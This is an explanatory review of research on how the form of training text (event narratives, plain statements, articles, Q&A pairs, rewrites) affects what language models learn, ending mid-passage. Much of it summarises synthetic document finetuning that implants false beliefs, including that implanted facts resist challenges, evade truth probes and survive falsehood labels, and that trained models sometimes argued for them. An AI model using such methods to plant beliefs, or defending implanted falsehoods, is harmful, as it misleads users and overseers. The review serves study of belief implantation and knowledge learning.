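# Facts told as events or as plain statements in training data: effects on what language models learn, retrieve and generalize

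## What it means to present a fact as an event

A language model is a program that computes how probable each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) is, given the preceding text. Its developers first train it on a vast body of ordinary documents, a stage called pretraining. At each position in a document, the training procedure adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make the token that actually came next a little more probable. The procedure treats facts like any other text. If a model completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris", it does so because training has made "Paris" a probable continuation. A model's parametric knowledge is what it can produce from its weights alone, without a source text in the prompt, which is the text the model responds to. In-context information is information that a user puts into the prompt.

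Developers can add facts to a model's weights after pretraining. Continued pretraining uses more ordinary documents and the same next-word objective, while finetuning uses a smaller, chosen set of texts. No sharp line divides the two. Zhao, Awasthi and Haghtalab (2025), in *From Style to Facts*, finetuned on sets of roughly 10,000 to 100,000 tokens, which they take to be the common case, and they regard much larger runs as effectively continued pretraining. But Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, used about 20 million tokens for a single false fact. Their method, synthetic document finetuning, trains a model on thousands of documents written by another language model, all of which presuppose the chosen fact.

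Whatever the scale, someone has to decide whether the training texts state the fact in a plain sentence or mention it in an account of things that happened to particular people. That decision may change what the model learns, which questions it can answer afterwards and how far it can reason with the answer.

### One fact in four forms

Experimenters usually reduce a fact to a triple of subject, relation and object. Zhang, Li and Wu (2024), in *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models*, invented triples such as (Andoria, capital city, Copperton) so that the facts could not already be in any model's training data. Some facts don't fit this format well. Slocum and colleagues cut longer descriptions into single claims for an editing method that needs a subject and an object, but a claim like "The amendment passed by 52%-48%" had too little context for the model to connect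 it with the other claims about the same vote.

Andoria's capital fits the triple well, and a writer can still convey it in very different texts. As a plain statement:

> The capital of Andoria is Copperton.

As an encyclopedia entry:

> Copperton is the capital of Andoria and its second-largest city. It lies on the River Senn, 60 kilometres from the coast. Parliament moved there from the port of Velm in 1921, after a flood destroyed the old assembly hall.

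As a news report:

> Copperton, 4 March. Bus drivers blocked the road to parliament on Tuesday to protest against a fuel tax. Ministers reached the chamber on foot, and the vote began two hours late. The strike was the third this year in Andoria's capital.

As a short story:

> Mira needed a stamp only the ministry could give, so she sold the goat and bought a ticket to the capital. The bus crossed half of Andoria in the rain. At dawn the driver shook her shoulder. "Copperton," he said. "Ministry's up the hill."

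| Form | Words | Name that comes first | Words between the two names | Added matter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain statement | 6 | Andoria | 1 | None |
| Encyclopedia entry | 39 | Copperton | 4 | Size, location, a move and its cause |
| News report | 41 | Copperton | 38 | A strike, its cause, a delayed vote |
| Short story | 45 | Andoria | 10 | A traveller, her errand, how she paid for it |

Word order matters more than tone here because, in next-word training, it determines which prediction the training strengthens. In the plain statement, "Copperton" follows "The capital of Andoria is", which is close to the question a user would later ask. The encyclopedia entry opens with "Copperton", so there is nothing before it to predict it from, and training instead strengthens "Andoria" as a continuation of "Copperton is the capital of". A human student would hardly notice the difference, but it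 matters for a model because of the reversal curse, in which a model trained on "A is B" often fails when given B and asked for A.

The texts also differ in how far apart they put the parts of the fact. No sentence in the news report or the story states that Copperton is the capital of Andoria. A reader of the report has to connect the dateline to the last sentence, and a reader of the story has to infer that the bus has arrived where Mira's ticket was meant to take her. Other words appear near the name ("bus", "ministry", "hill"), and the encyclopedia entry puts a rival city, Velm, next to "parliament". If a model learns associations between words just because they are near each other, it will learn different ones from each text.

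The longer texts also include reasons. Mira goes to Copperton because the ministry is there, and it is there because Copperton is the capital. The story includes this consequence along with the fact, so if someone later asks the model where an Andorian must go for a ministry stamp, the training text has already covered the answer.

Readers take an encyclopedia entry or a news report as a claim about the world, and a short story as invention even where its background is accurate. Language models may not learn this distinction in training. Slocum and colleagues began every synthetic document with a notice that it was meant to make a language model believe something false. The notice weakened the model's belief in blatant falsehoods, such as an inverse cube law of gravity, but had little effect on its belief in more plausible ones. Only training on chats with an explicit instruction to pretend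 fully prevented the model from believing the false facts. The documents were imitation articles rather than short stories, so the result is at most a reason to doubt that presenting a text as fiction keeps a model from believing its contents.

### What "narrative" means, and what a model has lived through

The word "narrative" means different things in different papers. Zhang and colleagues call one of their training sets "Narrative", but it consists of plain statements built from templates such as "The capital city of {country} is {city}." The paper's poor results for "narrative text" are therefore not evidence about stories. The "detailed narratives" that Slocum and colleagues implant are multi-paragraph descriptions of a world in which the false fact is true, with background and implications. In *Teaching Claude Why*, by Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), narratives are fictional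 stories in which an AI behaves well. *On the Diversity of Synthetic Data* (2024) uses a prompt for textbook units in "a narrative style akin to Michael Lewis", meaning lively exposition.

From here on, a plain statement is a sentence that states a fact with no scene or event around it. An event narrative is a text that conveys a fact through things that happen to particular people at a particular time and place. The story of Mira's bus ride is an event narrative, and so is the report of the strike, though it is less vivid. The encyclopedia entry also includes an event, the flood.

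The boundary is therefore a matter of degree, and Liu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) measure it that way in *Interpreting Narrative Mechanisms in Language Models*. They score a text from 1 to 5 on agency (how prominently it features people to whom things happen), event sequence and world-building, then average the scores. Stories written by Llama-3.1-8B averaged 4.05 for agency, compared with 1.78 for its explanations of the same topics. The researchers also found internal features of the model that are more active in more story-like texts. Switching these features off harmed the model's predictions most on the most story-like texts, whereas switching off random features did not have this effect. Models evidently represent the difference in form. But the automatic descriptions of many of these features mention punctuation and sentence endings, and the researchers did not test whether facts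 from stories are stored in a different place in the weights.

Johnson, Ash and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Narrative Content in Web-scale LLM Pretraining Data*, measured agency, setting and events in about 13 million passages of Dolma, an open pretraining corpus of three trillion tokens, and found these qualities unevenly distributed across sources, topics and formats. A model pretrained on such a corpus has therefore already seen story-like and expository text in different proportions and on different topics before a finetuning experiment compares the two.

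An event narrative in a corpus is also only a report of an event, which the model did not experience. A person who had made Mira's journey would have an episodic memory of it, with its time and place, as well as the semantic memory, or general knowledge, that Copperton is the capital. For the model, the story and the bare sentence are both strings of tokens that go through the same training. The nearest thing to a first-person case is text that the model learns to produce as its own reply. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) compares training on the same sentences as the model's own replies and as the thoughts of a character called Sam. Training on the replies changed the model's judgements about itself more than those about Sam, and training on Sam's thoughts did the opposite, but the interaction was at most 3.8 points. Even the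 weakest way of presenting the sentences kept 51 to 61 per cent of the effect that own replies had. Changing the speaker to whom a sentence is attributed therefore has a measurable but modest effect, and this is still an effect of differences between texts.

### A ladder of tests

Whether a model "knows" that Copperton is the capital depends on how one asks. The experiments use tests that rise roughly in difficulty:

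1. Verbatim recall. The experimenter supplies the beginning of a training text and checks whether the model reproduces the rest. Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025), in *FictionalQA*, require the last 50 tokens exactly. Success shows that the string is in the weights and need not show anything more.
2. A reworded question, such as "Which city is the seat of Andoria's government?"
3. A reversed question: "Copperton is the capital of which country?"
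4. A multi-hop question, which requires two separately learned facts. Suppose the model has also learned that Copperton is famous for its lion. The experimenter asks which animal the capital of Andoria is famous for, and the model has to supply the missing link, since "Copperton" appears in neither the question nor the answer.
5. Use in an unrelated task. A user asks for a diplomat's itinerary in Andoria, and the test is whether it leads to Copperton. Slocum and colleagues, having taught a model that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, asked it to program a smart oven and to estimate a bakery's budget for equipment maintenance.

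Authors differ on which rungs of this ladder they call "generalization", and the word can mean any rung above the bottom one. In *Novel-WD* (2024), a model has generalized a fact once it can predict the object from a paraphrase. *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (2024) calls that semantic generalization and uses a separate term, compositional generalization, for combining what several sentences convey.

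Rewording a prompt can affect whether a model produces a fact it was trained on. *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026) describes a small model, Pythia-410M, trained on 300 facts about capitals written as plain statements. The model produced the right capital 99.5 per cent of the time when prompted in the form it had trained on, but only 2.4 per cent of the time when prompted with "The capital of [country]:", so a single failed question is weak evidence that a model lacks a fact.

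Results also depend on how answers are graded. O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, taught models that an imaginary metal, Zorvathine, melts when cooled below −10 °C, then asked whether a Zorvathine vessel would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen. An answer that states the melting rule but doesn't conclude that the vessel would melt passes their lenient grading and fails their strict grading. The gap between the two scores measures how often a model states a fact without using it.

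Some questions are too hard for a model even when it has the relevant fact, so researchers usually test for this by giving the original model the fact in its prompt. O'Neill and colleagues' model reached 91 per cent under lenient grading with the fact in its prompt and 4 per cent without it. Zhao and colleagues were stricter and kept only tasks that the model solved in all five attempts with the information in context.

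Correct answers also need checking, especially in multiple-choice tests, which test recognition, while open questions test recall. *The Future of Facts* (2026) reports that the two abilities emerge at different points in training. In one of Kirchenbauer and colleagues' experiments, training Llama-3.1-8B on documents about invented events raised its accuracy on four-option questions about those events from 31.9 to 45.3 per cent. Its accuracy on questions about events withheld from training rose almost as much, from 30.5 to 43.4 per cent. Nearly all of the gain therefore came from something other than the particular facts, though without the withheld events it would have looked like learning them. The model may have picked up the kinds of names and answers that were common in the invented material.

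### What a fair comparison must hold constant

If a model trained on Mira's story answers more questions than a model trained on the plain statement, the reason could be length, since the story is more than seven times as long. An experimenter can repeat the plain statement until the tokens match, but this compares one text with seven identical copies. Wording the seven statements differently removes the repetition, but then the plain version has seven distinct texts and the story has only one. When the texts differ in length, an experimenter can't equalize both the number of texts and the total tokens. Slocum and colleagues faced this problem when they compared synthetic documents with plain expository text. The expository samples were shorter, so the researchers generated more of them to equalize the tokens. Zhao and colleagues allotted about 10,000 characters of training data to each fact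 in every format.

The number of distinct texts can confound a comparison between formats, and it is easy to overlook. Kirchenbauer and colleagues compared 100 structured fact sheets, each about a different invented event, with a much larger set of documents about the same events in five styles. Invented material made up 5 per cent of every training batch in both cases, so each fact sheet was repeated far more often. The researchers acknowledge that the comparison does not separate the effect of having few texts from that of having little variety in wording. The same problem affects studies of synthetic rewriting, in which a language model turns source documents into new training texts with the same content. In *Synthetic Rewriting as a Quality Multiplier* (2026), a study of continued pretraining in Portuguese, the number of unique tokens partly confounds the comparison. The paper proposes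 a control that adds unrewritten text until the numbers of unique tokens match.

Information content is harder to equalize. One of Zhao and colleagues' sample "Wikipedia-style" texts, about a mountain shrub, includes a request that the reader imagine crossing the Greater Khingan range, along with more than a dozen figures, from stem length to the number of people who drink the tea. Their sample question-and-answer pair contains one figure. Characters per fact may be equal over the whole data set, but each figure in the article still appears among many others.

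Giving an event narrative and a plain statement the same content is difficult partly in principle, because reasons and consequences belong to the narrative form. If a model trained on a story that mentions the ministry does better, the cause may be the story form or the extra information. An experimenter can test this by giving the other model the same consequence as a further plain statement, "Andoria's ministries are in Copperton." O'Neill and colleagues had a related problem because their varied training examples included worked consequences of each fact, which might have given away the test answers. They therefore ran a version with only recall and paraphrase prompts.

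Synthetic document finetuning has been successful, but its corpora mix genres. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) lists news articles, textbook passages, scripts and commentary. A good result for the whole mixture is by itself no evidence that the event narratives in it were effective.

A strong model asked to turn a thin article about a real city into a story may add correct details that the article lacked. The model trained on that story then learns from the rewriter's additions rather than from the change of form. *Synthetic Rewriting as a Quality Multiplier* used a single rewriter, Qwen-2.5-7B, and leaves open whether a stronger one would produce better training data. Invented facts reduce the problem because the rewriter can't have learned them already. It can't supply the capital of Andoria, for example, but it can still add general knowledge, such as that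 capitals have ministries. The best protection is to have one model write every version from the same source. Kirchenbauer and colleagues did this by having GPT-4o write the news articles, encyclopedia entries and blog posts about each event from a single fact sheet.

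## Experiments that teach the same facts through different kinds of text

No known experiment from 2025 or 2026 trains one model on event narratives and another on plain statements while keeping the facts, supporting detail, number of texts and number of tokens the same. Whether story form by itself helps or hinders learning therefore has not been cleanly tested. Several experiments come close by presenting the same facts as news articles, fact sheets, textbook passages, encyclopedia-style articles or question-and-answer pairs, and then measuring what the trained model can do. Each changes something else along with the form, so it is hard to tell which change produced the result.

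### Invented events as prose and as fact sheets

Kirchenbauer and colleagues have the best-matched texts. They had GPT-4o expand 100 short premises for fictional events, involving for example a sound-absorbing moat or a fleet of AI-driven ice cream carts, into structured fact sheets listing people, events, places, times and reasons. From each sheet, GPT-4o wrote fifteen documents: five news articles, three social media feeds, three corporate manuals, two encyclopedia entries and two blog posts. The researchers told it to give the news articles features such as on-the-ground reporting and quotations from people involved, which brings the articles close to event narratives. The manuals set out emergency procedures and are much less like stories.

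The researchers then continued training several Llama and Gemma models on samples that were 5 per cent invented texts and 95 per cent ordinary web text. They had also tried 50 and 100 per cent invented texts, but at those proportions the models appeared only to memorize the texts word for word. At 5 per cent, the models also got better for a period early in training at predicting documents that the researchers had withheld, which means they were learning something more general than exact wording.

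Fact sheets produced almost no such period. The models soon predicted the training sheets nearly perfectly, while their predictions of withheld sheets hardly improved. On four-option questions about the events, training on fact sheets raised accuracy less than training on any selection of documents did. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest that models may not learn a fact fastest from its most succinct statement.

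But repetition put the fact sheets at a disadvantage. The training data included only 66 of them, compared with about 1,000 documents, so by step 500 a model had trained on each document about three times and each fact sheet more than forty times. Repeating the same text that often encourages a model to memorize it, whatever its form. The questions also favoured the documents. GPT-4o wrote five questions about each document with the text in its prompt, and normally took each answer from a phrase in that text. If it had made up a detail while writing a news article, that detail could become the answer to a question, even though it wasn't in the fact sheet.

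It is also doubtful that the documents taught the models many facts, since Llama-3.1-8B improved almost as much on questions about events withheld from training. The two gains differed by half a percentage point, which is well within chance for groups of 1,984 and 1,052 questions. Part of the shared gain came from flaws in the answer options. The phrase "Western and Eastern" was an option in almost a third of the questions, including one that asked who had discovered something. For about a quarter of the newly correct answers on trained events, the model had originally ranked that phrase top. A model could learn to reject such an option from any text in the same general style. So when documents beat fact sheets on these questions, it may be because prose about invented events resembles the questions more closely than a list does.

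Kirchenbauer and colleagues trained some models on everything except the news articles and others on everything except the blog posts. Both groups improved on the questions about as much as models trained on all five styles. News is arguably the most story-like of the five, so a model can apparently learn about an event without news reports when it has manuals, blog posts and encyclopedia entries about it. This tests whether the news articles are necessary, not whether they teach better than the other styles, and the researchers did not train a model on news alone. Their released data would allow that comparison. One model could learn from a single news article per event, another from a single encyclopedia entry and a third from the fact sheet, all repeated equally often. But every text in the collection concerns an event, so the comparison would provide little evidence about facts such as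 a country's capital.

### Forty thousand documents for one false fact

Slocum and colleagues worked at a very different scale, training each model on 40,000 documents about one false fact. They started with a detailed description of a world in which the fact is true. A language model listed types of document that might exist in that world, such as academic papers, news articles and textbooks. It then proposed specific documents of each type, wrote them, and criticized and revised each draft. The documents averaged about 500 tokens, and a full set cost about $80 to generate with Claude Haiku 3.5.

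The researchers add 40,000 ordinary web pages to the set and begin each synthetic document with a short tag that the model is not trained to predict. Without these two measures, the finished model tends to mention the fact when answering unrelated questions. With the tag, the model can learn to mention the fact unprompted only after the tag, and it still relies on the fact when a question calls for it.

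The main experiments used 24 false facts and Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, a model already trained to follow instructions. The facts fall into four groups by plausibility:

- Egregious falsehoods, such as an inverse cube law of gravity.
- Subtle technical falsehoods. Slocum and colleagues give the example that children dream in black and white.
- False but conceivable events from before the end of the model's training data, such as the golfer Dustin Johnson rejecting a move to the LIV tour in 2022.
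- False events from after that date, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025. Nothing in the model's earlier training contradicts these.

Slocum and colleagues use "belief" to mean a pattern of behaviour, and they tested how far that pattern extends. In some tests, they gave the model a practical task to which the fact was relevant, or asked about one of the fact's consequences without mentioning the fact itself. In others, they challenged the model. They told it that it had just been finetuned on something false and should answer from first principles, asked it to find the errors in a text that assumed the false fact, or had it debate Claude 4 Sonnet, which argued against the fact, for four turns. For comparison, they also tried to implant each fact with a persuasive system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation) and with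 AlphaEdit, a method that alters selected weights directly.

Training on the documents worked best overall. Models trained this way used the false facts in practical tasks, except where the fact was egregious, and in estimates several steps removed from the fact. Even a false law of gravity affected a model's estimates of the chance of finding exoplanets. Prompted models did the same but often abandoned the false facts under pressure, whereas the document-trained models mostly kept to them and sometimes tried to persuade their opponent. AlphaEdit did poorly throughout. Longer reasoning made almost no difference. When a trained Qwen3-32B reasoned for up to about 1,200 tokens before answering, it switched from one version of the fact to the other in at most 10 per cent of cases.

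In a separate test, the researchers trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to distinguish true statements from implanted false ones. The probe identified most of the falsehoods among facts withheld from its training, but it failed on all the events dated after the model's training data ended and on three of the five dated before. In that respect, the most plausible implanted facts looked like real knowledge.

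A model that often hedged could still score highly on these rates, because Claude 4 Sonnet judged whether each answer fitted the false version or the true one, and the researchers discarded ambiguous answers. Later work supports the finding about pressure, however. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* describes 25 models, each trained on 10,000 documents about one fact. Their beliefs held up better under repeated push-back than those of a model trained to accept whatever facts its prompt listed.

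### What a document adds to an explanation

The success of the whole mixture does not show which of its properties matter. Slocum and colleagues tried several variations, and the one most relevant to form compared the documents with plain exposition. They generated texts that explained the false fact directly, with no special layout and no newspaper, journal or textbook as a setting. With the total number of tokens equal, the documents implanted the facts better than these texts did.

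The set of papers, news reports and textbooks did better than the set of explanations with fewer, longer texts, so the number of texts can't explain its advantage. Variety might, because a pipeline that produces several kinds of document will vary its content and vocabulary more than one that produces only explanations. Another possible reason is that a text written for a particular setting uses the fact as well as stating it, as when a manual for bakers includes an oven temperature in its instructions. The comparison does not separate these two explanations, and neither would make narrative the cause, since the more effective set mixed reports of events with papers and textbooks.

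In another experiment, the researchers kept the total at 40,000 texts and varied the number of different prompts used to generate them. At the lowest setting, the texts were only paraphrases of the original description. Training on these worked about as well as training on the most varied documents for direct questions, but more variety brought much better results on tests that required the model to use the fact elsewhere. The paraphrases were more than bare statements, because the original description included reasons and consequences. Including some consequences was evidently not enough to match the results from varied documents, though 40,000 varied documents will contain many more consequences.

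O'Neill and colleagues found a similar gap between stating a fact and using it, with far less data. They trained Qwen3 models either on one statement in two fixed formats or on 24 varied examples. The varied examples included rewordings, questions with answers, consequences set in small scenarios, and contrasts with the common belief the fact contradicts. The models were scored leniently, with credit for stating the fact, and strictly, with credit only for reaching the right conclusion. Lenient scores were 26 to 28 percentage points higher than strict scores after training on the repeated statement, but only 3 to 4 points higher after training on the varied examples. Extending the repeated training to 192 steps did not consistently improve scores on questions that required the model to use the fact.

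The scenarios are the part of this training set most like event narratives, but most of the gap closed without them. It shrank from 27.4 to 5.4 points when all 24 examples were prompts for recall or paraphrase. Slocum and colleagues, by contrast, found that paraphrases left a model poor at using a fact indirectly, perhaps because their test was different. O'Neill and colleagues' sample questions name the thing the fact is about, such as the metal Zorvathine, which gives the model a cue. Slocum and colleagues asked about safety rules in commercial bakeries without mentioning cake temperatures. Paraphrases may be enough when the question contains a cue, but using a fact without one may depend on training texts that connect it with many other subjects. Neither group tested this directly.

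Success on direct questions is a poor guide to whether a model will use a fact in other tasks. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained eight models on false documents and compared them with models trained on matching true ones. When asked directly, the models trained on false documents chose the false answer 95.8 to 100 per cent of the time. The models also played Guess the Capital, a game in which a fixed procedure turns factual answers into a scored choice of card. In the game, training on false documents raised the share of choices that followed the false fact by only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points. A study that used only direct questions to compare stories with plain statements could therefore easily miss a real difference.

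Slocum and colleagues also had Claude revise a set of poor documents, with a different aim each time. The documents contained contradictions, vague references to the fact and unfilled placeholders for names. Removing contradictions helped substantially, and so did stating the fact more clearly and directly. Making the documents more realistic mattered much less. If this carries over to stories, a story that states its fact would probably teach it better than one that leaves readers to infer it. Mira's bus ride, for example, would probably teach the capital better if someone on the bus said that Copperton was the capital, even if that made the story somewhat worse.

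The number of documents also matters, but how much depends on the plausibility of the fact. It typically took between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or about one to five million tokens, to instill a false fact. When the researchers repeated a smaller set of documents for the same number of training steps, the model's belief in the more plausible facts did not fall, but its belief in one egregious fact fell from 80 to 50 per cent when 2,000 documents replaced 40,000. A comparison of forms that used only plausible facts and direct questions might therefore miss any effect of variety.

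### Articles and question-and-answer pairs

Zhao and colleagues seem to reach the opposite conclusion about documents. They finetuned nearly 700 versions of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and Flash models on facts about real and invented people, animals, companies and other subjects. Each training text took one of five forms: a single question with its answer, a longer conversation containing such a pair, a role-played interview with the subject, a Wikipedia-style article, or a worked reasoning problem that used the fact as one step. They then gave each model six kinds of test, from direct questions to completing an article.

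The articles were among the least effective forms, with relatively low accuracy on every kind of test, especially direct questions. Question-and-answer pairs came close to the best result on everything except reasoning. They even beat the articles at filling gaps in articles and finishing their sentences, although models generally did best when their training format resembled the test. Zhao and colleagues held the amount of text per fact about equal, so that does not explain the exception.

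Part of the reason may be which words the model is trained to predict. In a question-and-answer pair, the answer comes right after a question that names the subject and the property. In an article, a figure can follow any kind of sentence, and the model is also trained to predict all the descriptive text between facts. The sample article, about a mountain shrub, describes an imagined trek, a harvest and a ceremony, and reads more like a travel feature than an encyclopedia entry. If the other articles were like it, the experiment is mild evidence that facts embedded in a scene are harder to learn from small amounts of text. But the article also packs many facts together, which a story need not do.

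The models learned numbers less well than categories, especially when trained on articles, but they nearly always got the order of magnitude right. When asked how many people had donated to a campaign, for example, one model answered 912 instead of 578. Accuracy also fell as the number of facts rose from 20 to 4,000, even though the researchers increased the training data in proportion.

The worked reasoning problems are closer to an event narrative in one respect, because the fact appears in the course of something else. In one example, the assistant estimates how many members of parliament a diplomat could hope to meet, and mentions along the way that an invented High Commissioner met 107. Models trained on such problems did better at reasoning tasks than models trained on any other form, but they were weaker on direct questions about the same facts. They still did fairly poorly on the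 reasoning tasks, although the original models could solve every one of them when given the information in the prompt.

A difference in scale probably explains much of the apparent conflict with Slocum and colleagues. Zhao and colleagues allowed about 10,000 characters per fact, or roughly 2,500 tokens. Slocum and colleagues used about 20 million tokens, some 8,000 times as much, and saw little effect from their documents below about a million. In an earlier experiment by Zhao and colleagues, Gemini 1.5 Pro trained for 40 passes over 259 Wikipedia articles about weather and sport in 2024, then answered only 11 per cent of exam-style questions about them correctly. Question-and-answer pairs focus training on the words that matter when there is little text per fact, but this focus may no longer be needed when millions of tokens of documents contain the fact in many different wordings.

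Slocum and colleagues' test of conversations fits this account. They generated chats in which a user made a request and the assistant answered as if the false fact were true. At that scale, training on both sides of the chat worked as well as training on documents. Training on only the assistant's replies, which is the usual practice, produced weaker belief in the false fact.

### Trusted sources and labels of falsehood

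News reports, textbooks and stories also differ in how much readers would trust them. A model could in principle learn this difference during pretraining, since only the contents of reliable texts help to predict other texts. If so, it might learn a fact less well from a short story than from a report, for reasons unrelated to plot or characters.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, showed that a model can learn such a habit. They replaced the names of famous people with made-up aliases and finetuned the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model in two stages. The first stage mixed definitions, such as one stating that the alias "xyz" stands for Cleopatra, with questions and answers about the aliases. Each definition began with one of two random strings used as tags. Definitions with one tag always agreed with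 the answers, so that questions about "xyz" had answers true of Cleopatra, while definitions with the other tag never agreed with them.

The second stage contained only definitions of new aliases, some with each tag, and no questions to show which definitions were right. The model still learned more from definitions with the reliable tag, and later answered more questions about those aliases correctly. The difference was small but consistent. Nothing in the second stage rewarded the model for favoring that tag, so the first stage must have changed how it learned from new text. The researchers call this implicit meta-learning.

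The habit carried over only partly to some kinds of question. When the researchers asked directly for the name behind an alias, the gap between the reliable and unreliable tags grew. But definitions with a third, previously unseen tag did better than those with the reliable tag. The researchers could not explain this, although the reliable tag did better when they combined the two stages into one. They also note that they used only toy data, so the size of any effect in pretraining on real documents is unknown.

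The apparent credibility of the source made no clear difference to whether models believed the false facts in Slocum and colleagues' documents. They rewrote the finished documents so that the people and institutions in them were well known and respected, invented but believable, or absent, and the trained models believed the false facts about equally in each case. Replacing technical language with lay wording weakened belief on some tests. The drop was largest on a test in which the model reads full descriptions of the true and false worlds, both in technical language, and judges which is more likely. The change in wording also made the documents more generic, so it is unclear whether the loss of authority weakened belief.

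The two findings are compatible. Krasheninnikov and colleagues used tags that perfectly predicted which definitions would be useful, whereas a famous name on a web page is at best a weak sign that the page is right. They also compared two sources within a single model. Slocum and colleagues compared separate models, each trained on 40,000 documents that agreed with one another. With that much repetition, a small effect of credibility might not show. Credibility could still matter when a fact appears only a few times or when sources disagree. A typical comparison of stories and reports would be closer to these conditions than to Slocum and colleagues' setup.

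A label that says a document is false ought to be a much stronger cue than a missing professor. The notice of falsehood described earlier was one of several that Slocum and colleagues tried, in documents and in chats, and most had the same narrow effect:

| Label or instruction | Format | Effect on belief in the false fact |
|---|---|---|
| One sentence saying the text is synthetic and meant to instil a falsehood | Document | Weaker for egregious facts only |
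| The same sentence, with a summary of which parts are false | Document | Weaker for egregious facts only |
| A statement that the document is a fake from "Makebelievistan" | Document | Weaker for egregious facts only |
| A notice of falsehood in the user's message or the assistant's reply | Chat | Weaker for egregious facts only |
| A summary of the false world, with an instruction to pretend it is true | Document | Belief prevented for egregious facts; weaker for others on the hardest test |
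| The same, as a system prompt | Chat | Belief prevented for all facts |

The models could understand the labels. When the researchers asked directly whether the documents were trustworthy, the models pointed to the disclaimer and said that the contents were false. Training seems not to have used that ability, or else the documents changed the models' answers despite it. Similarly, in a side experiment by Krasheninnikov and colleagues, even explicit negation only partly affected what the model learned. They used the words "is" and "is not" as tags, in a run with no first stage. When asked directly who an alias was, the model showed that it had learned the "is" statements better, but there was no such difference on questions about that person's attributes, such as the country where they lived.

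Slocum and colleagues suggest that the chats with an instruction to pretend worked differently because the model learned the false answers as part of a role, and went back to its usual answers once they removed the instruction. A simpler possibility is that the model could take the false replies from the system prompt, which contained the whole false description, without storing as much in its weights. The results from training on documents are some evidence against this, since some of the documents also opened with a summary of the false world and still implanted the more plausible facts. Training on chats with the instruction to pretend but without the description would help separate the two explanations.

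## Variety of wording and synthetic rewriting

If a hundred stories about Copperton taught a model the capital of Andoria well, the reason might be mainly that they varied in plot, characters and vocabulary, rather than that they were stories. For example, models learned to use a fact better from Slocum and colleagues' varied documents, which included papers and textbooks as well as news, than from paraphrases. Rewriting experiments help to separate the two explanations because they keep the facts the same while changing the number of texts, their wording or the order of their sentences.

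### One biography or five

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, invented 100,000 people and gave each a date and city of birth, a university, a subject of study, an employer and a place of work. They used templates to make a six-sentence biography of each person, with about 50 possible wordings for each sentence and the attributes always in the same order. They trained a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters only on these biographies, then finetuned it on questions and answers about half of the people and tested it on the same kinds of question about the other half. The model could learn how to answer such questions from the finetuning, but it could learn the test answers only from the biographies.

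The model had learned the biographies almost perfectly, yet it answered only 9.7 per cent of the test questions correctly. It did best on dates of birth, at 33 per cent, and these always came straight after the name. A larger model and more training did not solve the problem. With 682 million parameters and 1,350 passes through the biographies, a model still failed. What did help was giving each person several biographies:

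| Biographies of each person | Correct answers (%) |
|---|---|
| One, with the sentences in the usual order | 9.7 |
| One, with the sentences in a random order | 4.4 |
| Five, in different words but the same order | 41 |
| Five, with the same sentences in different orders | 70 |
| Five, in different words and different orders | 96.6 |

Reordering the sentences helped more than rewording them. Translating the biographies into French raised accuracy to about 40 per cent. Using the full name in every sentence instead of a pronoun also helped, which puts stories at a slight disadvantage because they use a lot of pronouns.

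To find out why variety helped, Allen-Zhu and Li trained simple classifiers to predict a person's attributes from the model's internal activations at different points in a biography. When each person had one biography in the usual order, the classifier's accuracy for the employer was only about 2 per cent until the word just before the employer's name, where it jumped to almost 100 per cent. The model had learned to predict the employer from all the preceding text, including the birth date and university, but a question supplies only the person's name. With five reworded and reordered biographies per person, the classifier predicted all six attributes almost perfectly before the first one appeared. Only the person's name reliably came before the employer in all five texts, so training tied the employer to that name.

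In another version of the data, some attributes always came in the same order, such as the university before the subject of study. The classifier then predicted the subject much better once the university had appeared. Stories that always told events in the order they happened could have the same weakness. For example, if every story about a woman's career went from her university to her first job, a model might learn to predict the job from the university and fail when a question gave only her name.

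Allen-Zhu and Li also had Llama write biographies in ordinary prose. These are closer to event narratives and mention moves to new cities, promotions and, in one case, a husband and three children. A model trained on one such biography per person answered only 10.0 per cent of the questions correctly, so telling a fact as part of a life story was not enough to make it retrievable.

However, one text per person can be enough if the model also trains on suitable data about other people. When the original training included questions and answers about half of the people, accuracy on the other half reached 86.6 per cent, with only one template biography per person. In a further experiment, adding another 100,000 people with five varied biographies each raised accuracy on the people with only one biography from 4.4 to 86.8 per cent, although their own texts were unchanged. Adding general text from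 Wikipedia and books had no such effect. A model already trained on varied texts about many people may therefore need less variety to learn about a new person.

### Four methods of rewriting

Allen-Zhu and Li recommend rewriting rare but important documents before pretraining. Several methods now do this with a language model, and they differ in how far the new texts depart from the original. Suppose a corpus has only one sentence about Andoria's parliament:

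> Parliament moved to Copperton from the port of Velm in 1921, after a flood destroyed the old assembly hall.

Web Rephrase Augmented Pre-training (WRAP), from *Rephrasing the Web* (2024), rephrases web pages in four styles. Lecture slides from LMU Munich describe these as simple language that a toddler could understand, Wikipedia-like prose, complex and abstract language, and questions with answers. In the last style, the sentence might become:

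> When did Andoria's parliament move to Copperton? It moved in 1921, after a flood in Velm.

Mistral-7B rephrased pages from C4, a large and noisy collection of web text. According to DAIR.AI's summary of *Rephrasing the Web (WRAP)*, a model trained on both real and rephrased pages reached a given level of text prediction in about a third as many steps as one trained on real pages alone, and was more accurate across 13 question-answering tasks. None of the four rephrasing styles is a story. *Rephrasing the Web* attributes the gains partly to the higher quality of the rephrased text and partly to styles that resemble the tests. To the extent that the second explanation is right, the gains came more from practice in a useful format and less from variety itself.

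There are only so many ways to rephrase one sentence. EntiGraph, which Yang, Band and colleagues (2024) present in *Synthetic Continued Pretraining*, avoids this limit by having a model list the people, places and things in a document and then write about the relations between them. The sentence above mentions Copperton, Velm, the parliament and the flood, which make six pairs. A text about the two cities might begin:

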